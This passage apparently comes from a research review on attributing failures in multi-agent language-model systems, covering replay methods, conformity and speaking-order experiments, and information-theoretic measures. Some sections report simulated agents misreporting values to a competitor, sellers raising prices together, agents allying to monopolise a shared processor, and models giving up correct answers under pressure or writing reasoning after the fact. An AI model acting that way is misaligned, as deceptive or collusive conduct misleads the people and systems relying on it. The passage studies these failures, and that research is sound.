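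Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) present a method called AgentLocate in *Who Broke the System?* A model acting as judge proposes which agent and step caused the failure, other models criticize the proposal and vote, and the judge is then trained on the criticism. Xia and colleagues report that the trained judge beats earlier methods on Who&When and a second benchmark, while the first proposal alone and the vote alone do poorly. As in EMFA, the judge reasons about what a correction would have changed but never makes the correction.

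Shah's Causal Agent Replay makes such replacements. It can resample an agent's decision at a step, force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the history or switch the model, and then continue the run many times. However, resampling a decision also means resampling every later one. Suppose a harmful choice can occur only at step 2, and the agent makes it in 30% of runs. Replaying a failed run from either step 1 or step 2 then reduces the failure rate from 100% to 30%, so step 1 appears to matter as much as step 2 although it did not contribute to the failure. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling the decision still makes a clear difference. The method found the planted cause in artificial examples, but Shah reports no accuracy on real agent logs.

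High scores on benchmarks with known answers can also mislead. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, plants one error in each run so that the correct answer is known. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that reads the words of one step at a time and can't compare steps. It found 100% of the planted errors in one system and 95.2% in another, using only the agents' written reasoning. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found 58.8% in the first system. Models trained on that system's answers scored almost perfectly, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added harmless reasoning after the error, because they had learned where the reasoning usually stopped. A score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a method can follow an error from one agent to another.

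Even a perfect method of this kind could not report an interaction. Suppose a support agent saves a list of customers in a folder meant for public files, and a publishing agent uploads the folder to the company's website without checking it. Correcting either mistake would have kept the list private, so both are decisive errors. The rule of taking the earliest decisive error selects the support agent. Shah's rule of taking the latest step that can still rescue the run selects the publishing agent, as long as that agent checks the folder in some of the replays.

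Each answer is correct by its own rule. But when only one agent acts at each step, a method that must return one agent and one step can only pick one of the run's steps, so it cannot return "interaction". EMFA, for example, reconstructs how information passed between agents and searches for loops. Without that search, its step accuracy on the generated systems falls from 50.0% to 33.3%. Yet when two agents keep each other in a loop, EMFA still has to return a single step by one of them.

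Suppose instead that the support agent emails the list to a public mailing list, and the publishing agent separately posts a copy on the website. If the rest of the run continues as before, correcting either mistake leaves the other leak in place, so there is no decisive error. Zhang and colleagues avoid this outcome by adjusting later actions "to ensure correctness". But that adjustment also repairs the second leak, and the first correction gets the credit for that repair.

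Other definitions allow for several causes. When no single correction is enough to prevent the failure, *DCFA* (2026) picks the step whose correction reduces it most. With two separate leaks, correcting either one alone doesn't reduce the failure, so the steps tie at zero. *ASCon* (2026) returns a list of faulty agents with their steps and types of error. That is a clear improvement, but a list of two agents doesn't show whether the failure required both mistakes or either was enough.

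Experts often disagree about which steps to blame. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experienced annotators independently mark every step that helped cause the failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three annotators marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Disagreement between pairs of annotators reached about 60%. Their dataset, MP-Bench, keeps all the judgments and ranks the steps by how many annotators marked them.

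According to In and colleagues, the annotators disagreed because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. One annotator might expect the agents to search the web first, while another is happy for them to start by writing code. Joint causes could produce the same pattern, since two people who blame different agents for the leaked folder can both be right that correcting the agent they blame would have prevented the leak. Some annotators may also have marked more steps than others. Neither the percentages nor a model's success at reproducing the annotators' ranking can distinguish between these explanations.

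### A design with four cells

In replays, the experimenter can distinguish joint from separate causes by replacing each agent alone and both together. She needs a reference version of each agent that handles the customer list properly in almost every run. She then runs the same task in four arrangements, or cells, and counts how often the list becomes public. The table shows four possible results.

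| What is going on | Neither replaced | Support agent replaced | Publishing agent replaced | Both replaced | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure needs both agents' mistakes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.8 |
| Either agent's mistake is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Each agent adds its own share | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The cause lies elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

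When the failure requires mistakes by both the support agent and the publishing agent, replacing either one alone lowers the failure rate by 0.8. An engineer who replaces only one of them would therefore blame that agent. The two effects add up to 1.6, but replacing both agents also lowers the rate by only 0.8. Shah uses Shapley values to avoid this double counting.

When either mistake is enough to cause the failure, the same two engineers would each conclude that the agent they replaced did not cause it. They would get the same results if neither agent had anything to do with the failure. Engineers can distinguish these cases only by testing the fourth cell, with both agents replaced. They are most likely to leave out that cell because neither agent seemed to matter.

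The experimenter should report all four rates and not only the contrast, which is zero in two quite different rows.

She will also need a lot of runs. If a cell has n runs and a true failure rate of p, the variance of its measured rate is p(1 − p)/n. The contrast adds and subtracts four such rates, so its variance is the sum of all four. With 30 runs in each cell and rates near one half, the 95% margin of error is

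1.96 × √(4 × 0.25 / 30) ≈ 0.36.

A contrast of 0.8 would be obvious, but one of 0.3 could not be distinguished from zero. Even a true contrast of 0.4 would miss statistical significance about two times in five. The margin for a single swap, which involves only two cells, is about ±0.25 with the same number of runs per cell.

Reducing the margin on the contrast to ±0.1 takes about 385 runs in each cell, or 1,540 in all. If some tasks are much harder than others, using the same tasks in every cell helps because the differences in difficulty largely cancel out. In a team of five agents, testing every pair requires 16 arrangements: one with nobody replaced, five with one agent replaced and ten with two. This gives ten contrasts, and if none of them is real, the usual 5% threshold will still produce an average of one false positive for every two such experiments. An experimenter who is interested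 in a particular pair should therefore choose it before seeing the results and test only that pair.

A positive contrast doesn't show that anything passed between the agents, since a voting rule can also produce one. To test the exchange, the experimenter keeps both original agents and changes what the second one receives. For instance, she could remove the customer list from the folder just before the publishing agent opens it. If the leak stops, the failure passed from one agent to the other through that file.

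### Which part of the message matters

A message can contain an answer, an argument for it, and information about who sent it. Batra and colleagues varied these separately in the first round of a debate, in cases where an agent had read a message from a peer that disagreed with it. They divided the probability that the agent gives the peer's answer by the probability that it repeats its own, then took the natural logarithm of this ratio. An increase of 1 logit multiplies the ratio by about 2.7.

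On Qwen3.5-9B, showing only the peer's final answer shifted this measure by 0.59 logits toward the peer, compared with showing no peer. Showing only the peer's reasoning, with the final-answer line removed, shifted it by 1.31 logits. The answer thus multiplied the ratio by 1.8, and the reasoning multiplied it by 3.7. The two shifts add up to roughly the effect of the whole message, so Batra and colleagues can attribute 69% of the influence on this model to the reasoning.

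That percentage is harder to interpret for the other two models. The effect of the whole message was 0.69 logits larger than the sum of the separate effects of its answer and its argument on Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.43 logits smaller on Gemma 4 E4B. An answer and an argument can interact inside a message much as two agents can in a system, and when they do, the contribution of each can't be given as a single number.

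Batra and colleagues also swapped the labels on two texts, so that the agent read a peer's response, unchanged, as its own previous one. Labelling the text as the agent's own shifted the agent toward it by 0.75 logits on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma. Moving the text within the prompt without changing its label made a difference of at most about 0.03 logits. The effect of the label fits an experiment by Chen and colleagues, cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, in which models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 points more often when it came from a user, a tool or a memory than when the identical words appeared as their own thought.

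An agent's answer also depends on what it reads about its peer. When Batra and colleagues changed the description of a peer's track record from poor to strong, the agents moved toward the peer's answer by 0.56 to 1.91 logits. Changing the peer from a member of the public to a professor had a smaller effect on every model, and almost none on Llama. An experimenter who replaces a weak reviewer with a strong one and also renames it "senior reviewer" has therefore made two changes.

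These results concern probabilities, not failure rates. A shift of one logit can reverse a close decision but may not change a confident one. Edits can also reveal when an agent settled on its answer, which reading the conversation can't. Batra and colleagues interrupted Qwen just after it had read its peers' messages and before it had written any reasoning. In 65.4% of the cases where Qwen later changed its answer, it already gave the new answer when interrupted. When Qwen changed its answer without seeing any peers, the figure was 22.3%. Much of the reasoning in the debates was apparently written after the decision it was supposed to explain.

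A very small edit to a message can mislead an agent. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), the researchers edited messages that reached the right conclusion, changing only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it. At least 95% of the text stayed the same, including the evidence and the steps of the argument. The receiving agents could answer all these questions correctly from the evidence alone, but the altered conclusion made agents from two of the three model families tested switch to the wrong answer. This is compatible with Batra and colleagues' finding that reasoning has more influence than a bare answer, because sound reasoning can make a wrong conclusion seem more credible.

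The same study looked at mistakes that upstream agents had made naturally. DeepSeek-V3.2 had cited the correct evidence in 97% of the cases where it abandoned a correct answer to follow such a mistake, and Kimi K2.6 had done so in 100%. These agents had not overlooked the evidence, so giving them more of it would probably not have helped.

### If one agent with scripted peers fails

In the most extreme form of replacement, scripted peers stand in for every agent but one. In a typical test, a model answers a question alone and is then told that several other models all chose a different answer. According to *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), Zhu and colleagues and Weng and colleagues established in 2025 that language models conform under such pressure. The 2026 study repeated the test on 23 open-weight models. When the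 group was unanimous and wrong, models gave up their own correct answers on an average of 22.8% of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. The average was 71.0% when the models had to recall facts without a list of options.

These results support a serious objection to the idea of interaction-emergent failure. In the test, the model gave in to a few sentences that an experimenter wrote and attributed to agents that didn't exist. According to the objection, if the same model gives in during a real debate, the debate has only exposed a weakness the model already had, and the failure belongs to the individual model.

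Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, strengthen the objection by removing even the imaginary peers. They tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. After a model answered a question, they inserted six lines asserting the wrong answer it was most likely to give, then asked again. The table shows how often models switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

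| What the model read before answering again | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same line from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same line from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect occurred without a speaker. Naming ordinary people reduced it, and presenting the wrong answer as text from an unknown webpage produced 74.8%. Repeating one line could also persuade a model more than having additional speakers say it. If a coordinating agent quotes the same opinion three times, the model reading it may well treat it like three opinions. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), another test with six scripted peers, models changed their answers in 25.3% of cases when no peer committed to an answer and in 34.9% when all six did.

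The objection is right that the weakness belongs to the individual model, and that "conformity" overstates what may be mostly a response to repeated text. But it rests on confusing the claim that a failure needs interaction to occur with the claim that tests of a single agent could not have predicted it. Tests with scripted peers can refute the second claim but not the first. A model's tendency to accept wrong answers does no damage until it receives one, and in a running system the wrong answer often comes from another agent.

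How much damage an agent does by following other agents depends on what they send. In Hu and Qu's study, models gave up a correct answer 57.4% of the time when six people all asserted the wrong one, and gave up a wrong answer for the correct one 55.5% of the time when all six were right. As an illustration, suppose an agent has to decide yes or no after hearing two advisers, and errs 20% of the time when it decides alone. Suppose also that the same rates hold for two advisers, that all errors are independent, and that the agent keeps its own answer when the advisers disagree.

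| Error rate of each adviser | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions corrected | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 14.7% |
| 60% | 16.5% | 1.8% | 34.8% |

The agent and its tendency to give in are the same in both rows. The tendency lowers the agent's error rate by about 5 points when its advisers are good and raises it by about 15 when they are bad. The increase is an interaction-emergent failure because it disappears when the agent decides alone. It can be predicted using only tests of single agents and an assumption about how often their errors coincide.

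A claim that single-agent tests cannot predict a failure is always about a limited set of tests, and whoever makes it should say which ones. Any conversation consists of individual agents responding to what they have read. In principle, one could therefore calculate the probability of every outcome without running the agents together, given a complete list of how each agent responds to every possible history, at least if the list also covered how tools and files behave. But nobody can build such a list, because the number of possible histories grows enormously with every message.

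An experimenter can record the messages that agents send one another, then give them to single agents as scripts and measure the responses. From these responses she calculates how often the group should fail, and she compares that rate with how often it does fail. If the two rates match, the failure needed interaction, but tests of single agents could predict it. If the group fails much more often than predicted, the scripts lack something that matters, perhaps because the agents' replies over several rounds produced messages that weren't in the recordings.

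The objection has more force when it comes to repairs. If a model accepts a repeated claim from a webpage as readily as from another agent, rearranging the team will leave much of the problem in place, and the developer may do better to work on the model. But simply telling the model to resist can make it reject good advice too. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* measures how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers are wrong and how often it accepts a correction when they are right. An instruction to favor its own answer made a model reject its peers whether they were right or wrong. In the example with two good advisers, ignoring them completely would raise the agent's error rate from 14.7% back to 20%.

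## Changing the order of messages and who hears whom

An experimenter can keep every agent and message but change the order in which the agents speak, or which agents receive which messages. If a failure depends on what agents pass to one another, these changes should often affect it. But people use "shuffling" for two different tests, and confusing them can lead to the opposite conclusion.

Suppose the three code reviewers write their comments separately, and a fourth agent reads all three before deciding. The experimenter can reorder the comments in the fourth agent's prompt without changing their text, so any systematic change in the decision comes from the order.

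Alternatively, the reviewers can speak in turn, each reading the earlier comments, and the experimenter can change who goes first. The reviewer who previously went first now reads a colleague's opinion before writing, so that reviewer and everyone who speaks later may write something quite different. This test therefore measures the combined effect of the agents' positions and the changes in what they write.

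### How early speakers can mislead the rest

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained why speaking order can matter even if everyone reasons perfectly. In their model, agents take turns choosing between two answers that are equally likely at the start. Each agent has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, that points to the right answer, say, 70% of the time, independently of the other signals. An agent sees the earlier agents' choices but not their signals. It picks the more probable answer given all it knows, and tosses a coin if the two are equally probable.

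The first agent follows its signal. If the second agent's signal agrees with the first agent's choice, it makes the same choice. If not, the evidence is balanced and it tosses a coin. The chance that both choose the wrong answer is therefore

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195.

By the same reasoning, the first two agents both choose the right answer with probability 0.595 and disagree with probability 0.21. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

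If the first two agents agree, the third should copy them even when its own signal points the other way. The first agent's choice is worth one signal, which cancels the third agent's own, and the second agent's choice adds a little more evidence for the answer they share. Because the third agent copies regardless of its signal, its choice gives the fourth no new information, so the fourth and all later agents copy too. This is called an information cascade. Since every disagreement restarts the process, the share of sequences that settle on the wrong answer is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7%.

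The table compares this with other arrangements of the same agents. All the groups have eleven members and decide by majority vote.

| Who hears whom | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 30.0% |
| Ten agents hear only the first agent's choice | 27.2% |
| Each agent hears all earlier choices | 24.7% |
| Nobody hears anyone | 7.8% |

A group can fail less often than one agent even though interaction causes most of its failures, so comparing the two can hide the harm done by the exchange. Here, one agent fails 30% of the time, and the sequence of eleven agents fails 24.7% of the time. The same eleven would fail only 7.8% of the time if they voted silently, so the exchange accounts for at least 16.9 of the 24.7 points, or more than two thirds of the group's failures.

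No agent in the model makes a reasoning mistake, and the eleventh agent is wrong less often than it would be alone. The group still does badly because the agents' choices soon stop revealing their evidence.

Unlike these agents, language-model agents usually read one another's reasons as well as their choices, so a late speaker may learn what evidence an early one had. They also make some of the same errors. If all eleven agents had the same signal, every arrangement in the table would fail 30% of the time, so the exchange would make no difference.

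In the model, the outcome also depends heavily on the first speaker. If its signal is wrong, the sequence settles on the wrong answer 73.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% if its signal is right. In a silent vote of eleven, the majority is wrong 15.0% of the time when any given agent's signal is wrong and 4.7% when it is right.

### First speakers in real debates

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested how speaking order affects language models. Each team had two copies of a weak model and one strong model. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, reading everything said so far, and the majority in the last round decided the answer. The strong agent spoke either first or last in each round. Xu and colleagues formed ten pairs from seven models by Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, and gave each team 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks.

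The strong agent's influence is the percentage of questions on which the group adopted its answer. The percentage covers only questions where the two models had given different answers alone and the debate ended on one of those answers.

| Benchmark | Influence, strong last | Influence, strong first | Accuracy, strong last | Accuracy, strong first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 63.2% | 82.2% | 73.9% | 75.0% |
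| GPQA Diamond | 53.6% | 74.8% | 58.6% | 60.7% |
| SuperGPQA | 45.2% | 81.1% | 49.3% | 54.0% |
| AQuA-RAT | 73.3% | 81.4% | 84.0% | 85.5% |
| Average | 58.8% | 79.8% | 66.4% | 68.8% |

Speaking first raised the strong agent's influence by 21 points on average. The increase appeared in all 40 combinations of team and benchmark and ranged from 0.1 to 58.5 points. It shrank by about 0.4 points for every extra point of difference in accuracy between the two models. The effect on accuracy was much smaller and less consistent. Accuracy was higher with the strong agent first in 30 combinations and lower in 8.

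In one example, the question was what determines the dimensions of a key, the small part that locks a wheel to a shaft. Alone, the strong model correctly chose the shaft's diameter. When it spoke after two weak agents that had both chosen the key's thickness, it immediately adopted their answer, and the correct one never came up in the discussion.

However, when the strong agent spoke last, it also read two answers, usually identical, before writing its own. The effect may therefore come as much from facing a majority as from the order itself. An experimenter could test this by putting the strong agent in the middle, where it would read only one other answer first, or by using two different weak models that often disagree.

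Another experiment supports the idea that the strong agent gives in too easily. Xu and colleagues kept it last in the order but told it to be less agreeable, by challenging flaws in others' reasoning and changing its answer only on strong evidence. Its influence rose from 58.8% to 68.4%, and the group's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 68.1%. The same instructions hardly affected the accuracy of the two strong models when they worked alone. Telling the strong agent to be more agreeable lowered the group's accuracy by 5.1 points. When the strong agent was told to be less agreeable and the weak agents were told to be agreeable, the strong agent's influence rose further, to 71.4%, but the group's accuracy fell back to 67.2%, so more influence for the strong agent was not always better.

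The debates did better than a simple cascade would. If the first agent is more accurate than the others and they know it, the cascade model predicts that they copy its answer at once, so the group fails as often as that agent does alone. The strong models scored 62.3% alone, and the groups in which they spoke first scored 68.8%. Either the weak agents contributed something or the extra rounds helped.

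Xu and colleagues did not take a silent vote, but its result can be estimated. They set the models to choose the most probable word at every step, so two copies of the weak model would nearly always give the same answer and outvote the strong one. A silent vote would therefore score about 41.3%, which is what the weak model scored alone. Compared with that estimate, the debates prevented many failures in either speaking order. The experiment shows that speaking order changes how much the exchange helps, but it does not show that the exchange made these groups worse.

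### The opposite result for finished messages

When experimenters rearrange finished messages, the last ones seem to influence readers more. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, had ten agents answer separately, then let each agent read the others' answers and update its own. They compared a fixed order with one that put the agents with the right answer last. On a test of logical deduction, putting the right answers last raised accuracy from 41.2% to 64.0% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 87.2% to 90.4% for GPT-4o-mini. A stronger model, qwen-plus, scored 94.0% with either order. Nobody could use this order in practice, because it requires knowing the right answers in advance.

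In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues used a fixed set of texts. They sampled 400 answers to a question and kept 40 right and 40 wrong. They then built prompts of increasing length, adding all the right answers first, all the wrong answers first, or the two in alternation. Prompts with all 80 answers differed only in order, but accuracy still varied. The final answer tended to match whichever group came last, right or wrong. Placing 20 opposing answers after 40 others changed the result by 50%. The test covered only a few questions and two small models, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere.

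The two studies are compatible. An agent may give the most weight to the last message it reads, but the agent that speaks last may have already abandoned its own answer, in which case its message only repeats what the earlier speakers wrote. The studies also used different models, which could explain part of the difference in their results.

### A lone reader as a control

Even a single model's judgments can depend on the order of the information in its prompt, as Echterhoff and colleagues found in work that Xu and colleagues cite. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) warns that a judge agent could have the same bias when it decides a debate. If shuffling messages changes a group's failure rate, shuffling documents might also change the failure rate of a single model that reads them.

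The control is a lone agent that took no part in the discussion and reads the same texts in the same orders. Suppose a group's failure rate is 10 percentage points higher in one order than in another. If the lone agent's failure rate also changes by 10 points, its sensitivity to position is enough to explain the effect. If it changes by only 2 points, the other 8 must involve how the group uses the messages, such as an early reader passing its mistake on to later ones.

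To test the effect of speaking order, the experimenter records some debates in which an expert agent speaks first and others in which it speaks last. She then gives the records to a lone reader, placing the expert's messages either at the beginning or at the end. The table gives invented failure rates for the reader.

| | Expert's messages at the beginning | Expert's messages at the end |
|---|---|---|
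| Expert spoke first in the debate | 20% | 16% |
| Expert spoke last in the debate | 34% | 30% |

In this example, moving the expert's messages to the end of the prompt lowers the failure rate by 4 points. But having the expert speak last in the debate changes what the expert and the other agents write, which raises the failure rate by 14 points. Comparing only the records in their original order (20% against 30%) would show the net effect of 10 points but not the two opposite effects.

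One weakness of this control is that a rearranged debate may show a reply before the message it answers, which could itself confuse the reader. Short statements that don't refer to other agents would reduce this problem. Xu and colleagues did not include a lone reader, so it is unclear how much of their 21 points comes from position. The 80-answer test by Zhang and colleagues comes close to such a control, but it used different models and had no live debate for comparison.

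Interaction may still matter even if a lone reader makes the same errors as the group because, as with scripted peers, the failure may need other agents to supply the misleading texts.

### When shuffling changes nothing

Interaction can cause failures even when shuffling the speaking order doesn't change the failure rate. In the cascade model, all agents are equally accurate, so the group fails 24.7% of the time in every order. A tester who relied on Wimsatt's condition about swapping parts would find no violation, although most of the failures happen because the agents share their choices.

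The tester can see the effect of order by looking at individual cases. Suppose that in one case seven of the eleven agents have a signal for the right answer and four have one for the wrong answer. A silent vote would always succeed, but if the agents speak in a new random order in each run, the group settles on the wrong answer in about 30% of runs. The average over all cases hides this effect because changing the order corrects the answer in some cases and makes it wrong in others.

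The tester should therefore keep each agent's private evidence the same in every run and count how often changing the order reverses the verdict. She also needs to repeat runs in the same order, because the coin tosses alone reverse some verdicts, as random word choice does in language models.

Agents in some groups influence one another even though speaking order makes no difference. For example, if all the reviewers read one another's first verdicts at the same time and adopt the majority verdict, it doesn't matter whose verdict comes first.

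Changing who hears whom is a more direct test. The eleven agents failed between 7.8% and 27.2% of the time depending on the network, although their evidence and the voting rule never changed. Errors the agents would have made without communicating, whether separate or shared, are present in every network, so they can't explain this difference. However, an agent that hears from ten others also has a longer prompt than one that hears from nobody, and the extra length could itself affect its answers. The experimenter can reduce this problem by padding the shorter prompts with irrelevant messages of similar length.

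### Fifteen simulated risks

Huang and colleagues simulated 15 risks to identify their causes. They say they changed only features of the interaction, such as the network, authority cues, the mix of agents or the incentives, and kept roles, prompts and objectives fixed. Some experiments depart from this, including a simulated market whose three conditions differ only in what the prompts tell the sellers.

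In the majority sway scenario, ten agents assessed a false news story over five rounds, and a summary agent gave the verdict. Seven agents searched quickly and favored popular sources, while three checked specialist sources. The summary agent wrongly called the story true in 6 of 10 runs. However, the scenario gave the majority misleading evidence from the start. If the seven fast agents judged as intended, a majority vote without any exchange of messages would have been wrong nearly every time. The exchange may therefore have prevented some failures.

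A related experiment is more informative because it varied which side had the majority. Some agents wanted to fix an overheating phone by slowing its processor, and others proposed a software patch, which was the correct fix. In eight runs, the moderator initially favored the patch. It kept to the patch in all four runs where seven of the ten other agents were engineers who supported it, and switched in all four where seven were analysts who favored slowing the processor. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 35 such experiments. The mix of agents mattered, but it also determined how much evidence the moderator read on each side, so a moderator working alone with the same reports might have switched too.

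Emphasizing an agent's authority had an even clearer effect. Five agents worked in sequence on a medical case. The second recommended the correct treatment, and the third, playing a senior clinician with strong biases, recommended a wrong one. The fourth checked the record, and the fifth wrote the final plan. The plan was wrong in 0 of 10 runs when the clinician's authority was not mentioned. It was wrong in 10 of 10 when the instructions to the last two agents emphasized the clinician's experience, even though those instructions also included a note that authorities can be wrong.

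The failure therefore depended on the cue. To find out whether it also depended on the clinician's message, Huang and colleagues would have had to remove the wrong recommendation both with and without the cue. If the plans were then correct in both conditions, the interaction contrast would be 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, the highest possible value. That seems likely, but nobody tested it. Huang and colleagues also did not give a lone agent the same recommendations and description of the clinician, so the failure might still be predictable from a single agent.

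In a resource experiment, three agents, A, B and C, shared one graphics processor. Each had a job with a 6-hour stage and a 4-hour stage, and only the first 20 hours on the processor were cheap. An agent that finished a stage went to the back of the queue but could "guarantee" another agent, moving it to the front. In four of six runs, A guaranteed C after finishing its first stage. It never guaranteed B, and in some logs it described C as an ally. When guarantees were free, A and C tended to take all the cheap hours, leaving B unable to finish. An $80 fee made this less common.

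Huang and colleagues call this outcome a monopolization failure. They had no condition without guarantees, but the rules are simple enough to work out what would happen in one. Each agent starts with $180, just enough for its first stage at the cheap rate of $30 an hour, and earns $500 for completing it. The second stage would cost $600 at the later rate of $150 an hour, which is more than the agent would have, so it can only finish during the cheap period. In an ordinary queue, all three agents complete their first stage, which takes 18 hours. The remaining 2 cheap hours are too few for a second stage, so nobody finishes. The alliance between A and C shut out B but raised the number of finished jobs from none to two. Whether the interaction caused a failure therefore depends on whether failure means excluding an agent or leaving jobs unfinished.

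The main text describes a single-agent condition for only one of the 15 risks, the failure to ask for clarification. When GPT-4o received an ambiguous request directly, it always asked what the user meant. It never asked when it was the first agent in a travel or trading pipeline, across four scenarios with three runs each. For example, it picked one of the towns called Springfield and planned the trip.

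This is weaker evidence for interaction than it looks, because the first agent in the pipeline failed to ask before it had received a message from any other agent. Its instructions to turn requests into plans or orders are a more likely cause, which would make its failure an effect of dividing the task. Giving the same instructions to an agent working alone would test this. Later agents also failed to ask in the two scenarios where Huang and colleagues evaluated them, and the first agent's message may have contributed by hiding the ambiguity.

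For the other risks, the results show what these groups do, and sometimes which cue or mix of agents changes their behavior. They don't show how often the failure would occur without the exchange. The table lists some of these cases and a comparison each one lacks.

| Scenario | Result | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents in sequence turn a technical report into an advertisement | Average distortion between 5.7 and 7.3 out of 10 for five products | One agent writes the advertisement from the report |
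| An agent with a map reports the values of locations to a teammate that it also competes with | 72 of 128 reports false | The agent copies the same values with no competitor reading them |
| A warehouse packer loses points while waiting for a slower picker | Packer took over picking in 9 of 10 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0 of 10 with GPT-4o-mini | A lone packer with the same penalties and a scripted picker |
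| Three sellers with equal costs set prices and send messages for ten rounds | Prices rose or stayed high in 1, 0 and 3 of 5 runs under three sets of instructions | The same sellers without messages |

The missing comparison matters most for the false reports. Huang and colleagues interpret them as a strategy for keeping the best locations, which fits well with the examples in which the agent understated a location's value and then took it. But models also make mistakes when they copy numbers. Rivalry would explain little of the 56% error rate if the agent misreported 50% of the values with no competitor to mislead, but most of it if the agent misreported only 2%.

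## What logs and case reports can show

After a live system fails, investigators often have only its log. The log shows what an agent read before it acted, but not what the agent would have done without reading it. With logs of many runs, investigators can also measure how strongly the agents' actions correlate with one another and with the outcome.

### Information that no single agent carries

Suppose two agents each prepare half of the data for an import job. Each picks one of two file formats at random, without telling the other, and the import fails if the formats differ. Whichever format one agent picks, the import fails half the time, so knowing that choice alone doesn't help predict the outcome, but knowing both choices is enough to predict it exactly.

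Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average amount of uncertainty about Y that disappears when one learns X. If X₁ and X₂ are the two choices and Y is the outcome, then

I(X₁; Y) = 0, I(X₂; Y) = 0, and I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 1.

Partial information decomposition, a method that Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information that two sources have about an outcome into four parts:

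- information unique to the first source;
- information unique to the second source;
- redundancy, which either source provides by itself;
- synergy, which only the two together provide.

The information from one source is its unique part plus the redundancy. In the import example, this sum is zero for both agents, so the whole bit is synergy. If both agents always used the same format, and the import failed whenever they used the older one, either agent's choice would reveal the outcome and the whole bit would be redundancy.

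Three measurable quantities generally can't determine four unknown parts, so the analyst has to define one part separately. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Suppose two reviewers independently approve half of all faulty changes, and a change passes only if both approve it. Either verdict alone provides 0.31 bits of information about the outcome, and both together provide 0.81. The common rule gives a synergy of 0.50 bits, while a rule that assigns no redundancy to independent reviewers gives 0.19.

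### Ten agents guess a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied this method to a guessing game. In the main experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each name a whole number every round, and the group wins when the numbers sum to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many players there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react the same way, the total keeps jumping past the target, so they need to react differently from one another.

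Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules. The second added a persona for each agent, with an occupation, personality and values. The third also told agents to think about what other agents might do. The success rate did not differ significantly between the prompts.

One of Riedl's tests measures how much synergy two agents' present guesses have about the same two agents' next guesses, and takes the median over all pairs. Another uses the group's total error, V, which is the sum of the guesses minus the target. With Xₖ for the guess of agent k, adjusted for the target, and t for the round, the score is

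S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

If S is positive, the present total predicts the next total better than the separate contributions of the ten agents can explain.

Chance patterns in short records can look like information, so Riedl compared the real scores with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle mixes up which agent made which guess, removing any stable roles. Another shifts the agents' records in time, so each agent keeps its own pattern but its guesses no longer line up with the others'. If the real score is no higher than the shuffled ones, there is no evidence of synergy.

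Both tests found synergy under all three prompts, but the evidence that S is positive comes from all the groups combined. Only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Riedl combined the p-values from all the groups and got a joint p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. Combining them can reveal a tendency too weak to detect in one group. An investigator with the log of a single failed group would usually learn nothing from this test.

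The prompts changed how the agents coordinated. Riedl measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. The result was near zero under the first two prompts and clearly positive under the prompt that told agents to think about the others. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so this is good evidence that the instruction caused the difference. The best pair among the three predicted the error about as well as all three, which suggests that the agents coordinated mostly in pairs. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with a lot of both did better.

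The agents exchanged no messages but could affect one another, because every guess helped determine the feedback that all ten received. Their guesses might also be related because each agent reacted in a fixed way to the same feedback, even if the guesses had no effect on it. Riedl checked the results against a statistical baseline without synergy between agents, and they held. A more direct test would give each group recorded feedback from another group's game. If the synergy remained, reacting to a common signal would be enough to produce it.

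### Why synergy is not evidence of a harmful exchange

Synergy can be good or bad. It would still be one bit if the import job succeeded when the formats differed and failed when they matched. The two agents never communicated, so their failures come from dividing the task without specifying a shared format.

A common input can produce synergy even when the agents have no effect on the outcome. For example, a scheduler might pick one of four modes at random every hour. The mode determines which agents use a database and whether a maintenance program blocks it an hour later.

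| Mode | Agent A | Agent B | An hour later |
|---|---|---|---|
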